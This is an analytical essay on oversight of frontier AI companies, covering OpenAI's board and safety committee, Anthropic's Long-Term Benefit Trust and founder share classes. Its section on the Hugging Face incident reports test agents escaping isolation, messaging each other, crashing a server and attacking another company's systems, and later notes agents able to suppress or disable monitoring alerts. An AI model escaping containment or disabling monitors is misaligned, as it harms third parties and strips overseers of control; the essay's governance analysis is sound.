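A company with no rivals could still improve its models faster than its reviewers can assess them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure of progress called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months. By November 2026, it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and public models could manage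 tasks of up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

If this rate continues, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
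| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At one quarterly meeting, a committee might discuss models that can do 27 hours of work, and at the next, models that can do 48. If the company reviews its safety policy once a year, rules written for the 27-hour model would still apply to one that can finish a project of nearly seven working weeks. Being able to do tasks ten times longer does not make a model ten times more dangerous, and the trend may slow. Still, reviewers who rely on last quarter's tests will often be judging a weaker model than the current one.

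Measurement also gets slower, because someone skilled normally has to do a task to find out how long it takes a person. For a seven-week task, that alone would take more than half the time between quarterly meetings.

Releases also come quickly. Robinson wrote reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of at least one every three and a half months. If a model is ready just after a quarterly meeting, the committee must hold a special meeting, delay the release by almost three months, or leave the decision to managers. A company could reduce the problem by reviewing its policy whenever its models improve by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates.

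OpenAI seems to have shortened its testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had given some testers only days with its newest models, down from several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, since a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but automation cannot fully replace people who need weeks to think of new things to try.

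OpenAI defends fast releases as "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, watching for problems and strengthening its safeguards. Real users find faults that laboratory tests miss, and frequent releases can keep each change small. Robinson objects that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Learning from mistakes is a good policy only while the company and everyone else can recover from them.

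### Can commercial success make AI safer?

Revenue pays for research that few other organizations could afford. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent running its models for customers. Safety researchers need access to powerful models, and a company without revenue would struggle to provide it. But the research budget also pays for making models more capable, so the benefit to safety depends on how the company divides the money. A large cash reserve helps safety more directly because it lets a company wait.

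Accidents also hurt business, because customers who can leave at short notice can drop a dangerous product as quickly as a late one. Insurers might add to the pressure to be safe by charging careless companies more, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. If a company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose no more from an accident that does $20 trillion of harm than from one that does $2 trillion, because either could wipe out their investment.

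## Authority on paper and authority in practice

A board can have a clear legal right to make a decision and still not control it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who knows less than a subordinate keeps the right to overrule them but usually approves their proposals.

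OpenAI is a good test of this distinction because its nonprofit has had formal authority over the business since the for-profit arm began in 2019, and events since then have shown how much authority it has in practice.

### Why uninformed committees approve

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who succeeds picks their own favourite, which is worth B to them. A boss who fails doesn't choose at random, because some of the projects would be disastrous, and instead accepts what an informed subordinate proposes. That proposal also suits the boss with probability α. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the boss can expect:

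E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The boss has real authority in the first term of the sum, and the subordinate has it in the second. The boss has the same formal authority in both.

Suppose an AI company needs a committee's approval for every release, and the committee learns enough to judge for itself in 20% of its reviews. In the rest, it approves the managers' proposal, which is what a fully informed committee would want 90% of the time. The committee then approves something it should have refused in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of reviews. Stronger legal powers would not change this figure, but if the committee could judge for itself in 60% of reviews, the figure would fall to 4%.

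A committee that knows little could also refuse what managers propose. If a bad release does five times as much harm as a good one does good, approving unseen proposals makes sense only when the managers are right more than 83% of the time. If it does 20 times as much harm, they must be right more than 95% of the time, and this committee should refuse everything it has not checked. A safety committee that takes catastrophe seriously therefore has good reason to make managers prove their case. But it would bring the company to a halt unless it had the time and staff to check most proposals.

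Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority towards subordinates. Part-time directors who review frequent launches against a deadline face both. Closer checking can also reduce subordinates' initiative, because they show less of it when the boss is likely to overrule them. Managers who expect a committee to repeat every test might run fewer themselves, though this seems a small worry at an AI company, which has to test its models anyway to sell them.

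### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Several people involved testified at the Musk v. Altman trial in 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and others of putting their own enrichment ahead of the charity's mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

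Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The board acted on a pattern of behaviour that included problems with "honesty and candor". According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report from the trial, Toner also said that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. The board had the power to forbid the launch, but Toner could not object beforehand because she did not know about it.

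When the board did act, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might follow Altman to Microsoft. Resigning normally costs an employee their income, and one resignation rarely changes a company's decision. But Microsoft had announced that it would offer a job to everyone at OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) recounts. Employees could then sign with little personal risk, and each signature made the threat more serious.

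Microsoft also ran the servers OpenAI depended on, so the directors had reason to worry about what it might do, whether or not it made a threat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he feared a mass departure from OpenAI and tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their service would continue. He also wanted to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. The board risked keeping full legal control of OpenAI but losing nearly all its staff. At the trial, Sutskever stood by his part in the dismissal but said of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed."

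Microsoft executives then discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the others later became a director, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Even so, a large investor helped choose the board of the company it had invested in, just after the previous board had defied its wishes.

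A better-prepared board might have won. Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had done. If the directors had published strong evidence, some staff might have supported them, and Microsoft might have hesitated to hire the rest. Poor preparation and weak bargaining power both seem to have contributed to the board's defeat, but the testimony does not show how much each mattered.

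In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate obeys an informed boss. OpenAI's directors gave an order they could not enforce, so better information alone might not have saved them. A decision to hold back an AI model would probably be easier to enforce than a dismissal, because the company only has to wait and few people would resign over a delay of several weeks. But directors may still hesitate to make such a decision because they know how the 2023 dispute ended.

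### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits in that state, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

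The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms, and Delaware's are very similar. Under one of them, the mission-only rule, the company's directors cannot trade the mission off against shareholders' returns in safety and security decisions, though ordinary PBC law lets them do so. In the hypothetical release decision, they would have to count all $50 billion of harm.

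However, the rule restricts directors' reasons, which outsiders cannot see. A director who wants a quick release can argue that the mission suffers if less careful rivals get ahead, and may sincerely believe it. OpenAI makes this argument easier by describing its structure as ensuring that its mission and its "commercial success advance together". Not For Private Gain (2026) also points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

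The Safety and Security Committee has more concrete powers. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 and named Altman as one of its leaders, according to OpenAI (2024), so the chief executive initially helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Under the 2025 agreement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model has passed all of the company's own risk thresholds. Its remit covers both the development and the release of models.

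The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He also receives the information that the company regularly sends its directors and anything else it tells them about safety. These rights don't entitle him to test results or incident logs that the board hasn't received. If managers don't tell the board about an incident, they don't have to tell him either.

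The company must also supply the nonprofit with reasonable staff, technology and other resources without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. That right would be powerful if the nonprofit had its own directors, but almost all of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says that it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance". At the time of the restructuring, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors sat on both boards. The figure is now nine of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements.

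Because the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit doesn't have to fight to find out what the company is doing, and directors who see the whole business may make better decisions about it. But the company's directors are also largely supervising themselves. If the SSC blocked an important model, nine people who also owe duties to the company could vote to reduce the committee's powers. They would have to notify California's attorney general before making any material change but would not need his consent.

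Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* lists six with commercial links to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a firm that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 lead banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who is independent.

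### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best public evidence of how the committee works. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many other occasions when the committee asked for more information before its final review and waiting for the answer delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is better than the 2023 board's record, since that board did not hear about ChatGPT in advance. The requests for information may matter more than the formal delays, because a committee that asks for more data before it approves anything is trying to judge for itself. In the release example, that was the only change that reduced the number of mistakes.

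The lack of resistance is harder to interpret. It may mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did little commercial harm. Kolter did not name the models or say how long they were delayed, so outsiders can't tell whether either delay helped a rival. He was also testifying in a trial in which OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit was in charge. His testimony shows that the committee can obtain a delay, but it doesn't show what would happen if the delay would seriously hurt OpenAI's business.

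### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. The table follows Not For Private Gain's account, which draws largely on OpenAI's own reports. The length of the attack comes from California's later lawsuit.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages | A team noticed that month but did not understand the significance |
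| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | Incident responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff fixed the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days | OpenAI did not notice for about a week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible |
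| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | It said that the SSC would oversee the investigation |

An OpenAI employee admitted afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The company also acknowledged that its automated monitors, which check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations.

Nothing public shows whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May, June or early July. If nobody did, the committee's power to stop the tests was useless, because it didn't know there was anything to stop. If somebody did, the committee let the tests continue or failed to stop them from resuming, which would be worse. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what the committee knew and when.

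Either way, the incident responders seem to have had real authority over the decision on 27 June. They probably had to decide quickly, without knowing what the agents would do next, and may have made a reasonable guess given what they knew. But the company's rules apparently let them decide alone whether to continue an evaluation after a model had behaved suspiciously, and three weeks later another company was dealing with the consequences.

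A review before release would not have helped, because one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. OpenAI has since deactivated it. The SSC's remit includes development, so it could have set conditions for testing such models or required reports of failures. It is also unknown whether it had done either.

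### California's lawsuit

In August, before California sued, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states urged the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe.

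On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and says the company broke its own policies. The complaint also covers other incidents, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information.

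Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

In its report of 26 August, OpenAI admitted that experimental models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident affected no customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, since Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

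OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also listed steps it had taken since July, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying affected organisations and creating a system for disclosing misaligned behaviour (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

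OpenAI is right that it is not alone, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. But Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to a vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests and considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. OpenAI's reply does not address the strongest part of Bonta's case, that staff saw warnings before the attack and carried on. The dates of those warnings come largely from OpenAI itself.

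The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is weaker evidence of concealment. The company and the state may count different things, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. The claim about a culture of growth will also be hard to prove, because a company that cared about safety could still have misread the warnings.

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. By early December, less than three weeks after the filing, there seemed to be no public ruling or settlement. The penalties would be small for a company valued at $852 billion unless the court counted a very large number of violations. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

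Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, rather than for breach of the 2025 agreement. Those laws let him target the company's conduct directly, whereas to enforce the mission-only rule, he might have to prove what directors were thinking, or that they considered the tests at all.

His complaint about the subpoenas, if true, shows that a state can have the same problem as a committee. California had the right to demand documents and, under the 2025 agreement, to meet the company's senior managers every quarter. But without the company's cooperation, it still could not find out how many serious incidents there had been.

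### A new director, but little sign of staff

Reviewing incidents on this scale requires staff, but the members of the SSC are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This was a reasonable explanation of why the nonprofit does no safety research, but it is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

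On 9 September, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government's AI testing centre, where he will take no part in work on OpenAI or in any model evaluation, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

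Few people are better qualified than Christiano to notice what a safety report leaves out, and he has no obvious inclination to reassure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He calls these numbers a rough statement of belief and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to make the risk acceptable. He also asks the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but his own committee has published hardly any such results.

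The appointment, made about six weeks before the deadline, gave the nonprofit a second director who does not sit on the company's board. This meets Delaware's condition, but California's wording is less clear. California required "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that a director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that one of the shared directors would leave the company's board. Instead, OpenAI appointed someone new, and since July it has added two more people to both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but suspects that its timing had more to do with public relations.

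OpenAI also promised to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published no report by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, although the first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI may say it still has time. The report would be a natural place to explain what the committee knew about the July attack.

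More information may come from outsiders. On the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If their findings go straight to the SSC, it will have a source that does not depend on managers. It may need one, because according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which could keep warnings from reaching even honest managers.

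### The committee and the five conditions of independence

| Condition | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Good access to what the company's board sees, but no stated right to raw evidence | Asks for more data before approving releases; unclear whether it heard the warnings before July |
| Power to stop | Strong: it can halt any release | Two formal delays, at unknown cost |
| Own staff and money | The company must provide reasonable resources | No dedicated staff publicly known |
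| Protection from removal by those checked | Weak: the agreement gives members no fixed term | No known attempt to remove anyone |
| Duty to answer to someone else | Partial: the nonprofit must meet California's attorney general twice a year | The content of the meetings is secret; no annual report yet |

On paper, the SSC clearly meets only one condition, the power to stop a release, and that power is untested when stopping is expensive. The duty to answer for decisions is weaker than it looks, because the directors who must meet the attorney general belong to a different committee, the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee. The agreement does not require the SSC to explain a particular approval or refusal to anyone outside OpenAI.

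Protection from removal would matter most in a serious dispute. Altman and eight other directors of the company sit on the nonprofit's board, which can presumably change who serves on the committee. The members have some informal protection, because removing Kolter or Christiano after a refusal would cause a scandal and the attorneys general would probably object. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 may also have thought they were protected, but most of them left the board soon afterward.

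For everyday decisions, the lack of staff seems a bigger weakness. OpenAI could require its incident responders to tell the SSC whenever a model gets past its controls, and under that rule the warnings of June and July might have reached somebody who could stop the tests. But with more than 80 incidents to read about, a few part-time directors could easily miss the one that mattered. They would need their own staff to investigate the reports and tell them which tests to stop.

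## Guardians whom investors can and cannot remove

If OpenAI guaranteed the members of its safety committee their seats, they could refuse a release without fearing dismissal, but nobody could dismiss them if they refused for bad reasons. Every mission guardian raises this problem. If investors can remove a guardian, it may do too little, because they could remove it after any decision that costs them a lot, but if nobody can remove it, it may do harm that the company has to put up with.

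The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians may do too much. They also accept the more common concern among critics of AI companies, that guardians may do too little. They call guardians "agents without principals". An ordinary manager works for owners, who can pay a bonus for higher profits and fire a manager who fails to deliver them. A company can't write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure the result, and nobody can fire guardians who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, which they call "double trouble".

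They know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors and whose missions sharply conflict with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the ice cream maker a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

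In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They said that selling there was inconsistent with the brand's social mission. Opponents boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned.

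The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Unilever then spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer cause it losses. One of the three lawsuits between the directors and Unilever was still running in May 2026. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

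Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Investors nearly lost everything, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety, including Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of a repeat, because investors can't remove the nonprofit, which still appoints every director.

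They contrast these cases with the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which also have outside investors and a controlling body with a mission. The Hershey Trust uses its income to support a school, so it benefits when the company sells more chocolate. Guardians and investors there rarely have reason to fight. This limits what AI companies can learn from Denmark's foundation-owned firms, whose good financial record may partly reflect missions that seldom conflicted with making a large profit.

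### How much can three companies prove?

Ben & Jerry's directors worked under Unilever for about 25 years, and OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled a business with investors for about seven. Two crises in those 32 years average one every 16 years, but with so few events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from one every four years to one every 130. This interval also assumes that both companies faced the same constant risk, which is implausible because one makes ice cream and the other develops AI. Outsiders also don't know what the Ben & Jerry's directors achieved during the 20 years of private disputes.

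Unilever's losses are also hard to attribute. It sold many other products, so its share price and its chief executive's departure could have had other causes.

Both boards lost because they had too little power, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Unilever used its control of operations and finance to keep the ice cream on sale, and OpenAI's directors couldn't keep their staff. Investors had no right to vote out either board. These cases are a good warning to guardians not to start conflicts they lack the power to win, but they don't show that guardians with enough power would defeat their own aims.

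OpenAI is a doubtful example of double trouble. Its directors complained mainly about Altman's honesty, and Fried and Reiter say only that his dismissal was "apparently" about safety in part. They also say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", but this can't be checked because nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had not dismissed him.

Whether guardians benefit the public depends on how often they are right and how much their mistakes cost. In the first invented release decision, waiting cost society $200 million and prevented $500 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $300 million. If guardians sometimes order the same delay when there is no danger, wasting $200 million each time, they must be right more than 40% of the time to do more good than harm. But if a mistaken intervention sets off a crisis and costs $1.2 billion, they must be right more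 than 80% of the time. Fried and Reiter give guardians a reason to avoid dramatic interventions, which can make a mistake much more expensive. A dispute over where to sell ice cream is very weak evidence of how often an AI company's guardians would be right.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians whom nobody can remove might work well indefinitely at other companies, and they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. They also doubt that guardians at only one or two companies would achieve much, because rivals without guardians would rush to take the business that the careful companies gave up.

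### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an experiment meant for "extreme events" rather than everyday business decisions. It has five seats, and trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The trustees have since elected new members in consultation with Anthropic.

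Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed to go public. Lichtenberg lists them as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic told investors that trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A trustee who can't interpret a model's test results has to rely on the company's explanation of them.

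The trust's main power is to choose directors. In 2023 it could elect only a minority of the board. It gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, according to Zinner, and filled the fourth seat in April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, Anthropic says, so he should be familiar with deciding whether a product is safe to sell.

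This majority lasted about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. So for at least four months, he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines, even though the trust had the right to a majority.

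Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. It also consults the trustees on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can also block important decisions. Loops presumes that the advance notice is meant to let the trust respond through its directors, which would reconcile the two accounts. The trust agreement could settle the question, but it was still secret in October.

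### Five classes of share

Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It now has five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
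| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can pick all three. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trustees still appoint new trustees by majority vote, but they must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which gives the company time to object but not a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

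The founders' vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days. Until then, they can keep it even if they give away nearly all of their stock. According to Lichtenberg, the founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Musk's economic stake in SpaceX is closer to his share of the votes, because he has a voting majority and a claim to about 42% of the profits, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

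If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A 60–40 split among Class A shareholders would then make the whole vote 60–40. Outside investors can't win a vote while the founders are united, but they could decide one if the founders disagreed, perhaps over how much to spend on safety.

### Who can end the trust now?

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust by agreement with the board or with the other shareholders. A "failsafe" also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch because investors could use it to end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They expected it to deter the trustees from doing too much.

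The trust can apparently still be overridden after the listing, but probably in a different way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that staff would receive special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. Class E shares can vote on "limited matters", which may include changes to the trust.

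Even if the old clause survives word for word, the founders' 50.1% probably changes its effect. If the clause counts votes the way other shareholder decisions do, outside investors can't reach any supermajority without the founders. The founders would need only about a third of the Class A votes to reach a two-thirds majority, and about half to reach three-quarters.

So investors may no longer control the kill switch that Fried and Reiter described in May. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff, who are mostly builders, control it. That would be good for a trustee who fears impatient shareholders. But the fourth condition of independence is that the people being checked can't remove the trustees, and when the trustees question a release, those people are the founders.

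### The trust wants to wait and the founders don't

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would be very profitable. The trustees have read the safety reports and want three more months of tests, but all seven founders want to release it next week.

The trustees can start by advising the company to wait, but their advice isn't binding. Anthropic's leaders decide on releases under the company's own policy, so the model will be released unless somebody stops it. The founders therefore benefit from any confusion or delay in the trust's response.

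The trustees could then ask the board to order a delay. If all four of the trust's directors agreed, they could outvote the other three, and managers would have to comply. But these directors don't take orders from the trust. Each must balance interests as PBC law requires, and may honestly decide the release is justified. If one of the four voted with the founders' side, the delay would fail by four votes to three. If one seat were empty, the vote could be tied, and Amodei would settle it if the old tie-breaking rule still applied.

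The trust can remove a director who disagrees and elect another, but it needs somebody suitable who can start at once. After Kreps resigned, it left the seat empty for more than four months.

The founders can't use their 50.1% vote to remove the trust's directors. They could ask the staff to help them overrule the trust, if the new rules allow it. Anthropic's staff may be able to get their way by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023. Many Anthropic employees own shares and would gain from a profitable release, although some senior staff are openly worried about AI's dangers. A public campaign against the trust would also embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety.

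Finally, the founders could threaten to leave. If five of them left the company that holds their special share, their 50.1% vote would lapse after 90 days. This would put the trust in a much stronger legal position, but Anthropic might lose the people who know how to run it. The trust's directors could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive first, but that would carry much the same risk.

Investors could sue no matter which side won. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. But the business judgment rule would protect a careful board in either case.

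The trust probably wins if it hears about the danger early, has all four seats filled, persuades all four directors and keeps enough of the staff from siding with the founders. If each condition independently had a 70% chance, all four would hold about 24% of the time. These chances are guesses, and the founders might give way earlier to avoid a public fight. Still, the founders can win mostly by waiting, because the trust needs several things to go right within a week.

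### Who can sue a trustee who does nothing?

Because the LTBT is a purpose trust, its founding agreement has to name someone who can enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, says that Anthropic itself can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both would usually profit from a release, so they have much less reason to sue a trustee for letting a dangerous model through than for blocking a release.

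Members of the public can't enforce the trust, even though it exists to protect them. No attorney general has had the leverage over Anthropic that two had over OpenAI in 2025, because Anthropic began as a company rather than a charity.

The other checks on a passive trustee are weak. Fellow trustees can decline to renew a trustee's one-year term, but they can use the same power to drop the only one who raises objections. The trust also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. This is more than OpenAI's nonprofit has done so far. The trustees could use the commentary to explain what they objected to and what happened next, but the report is published by the company they are supposed to check.

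*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from 2024, warns that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power even if nobody intended that. Anthropic could easily address this concern by publishing the whole agreement. Publication would also show whether trustees have any duty to investigate. That duty matters more than the right to sue, because a court can tell whether a trustee read the safety report more easily than whether the trustee should have objected to a model.

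### Does founder control protect safety?

Founder control gives Anthropic some protection from the stock market. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company wanted the special votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. A bidder who planned to cut safety work couldn't buy Anthropic without the founders' consent, however much it offered the other shareholders. This directly addresses amoral drift. The founders could also accept a lower share price for a few months while testers finished their work.

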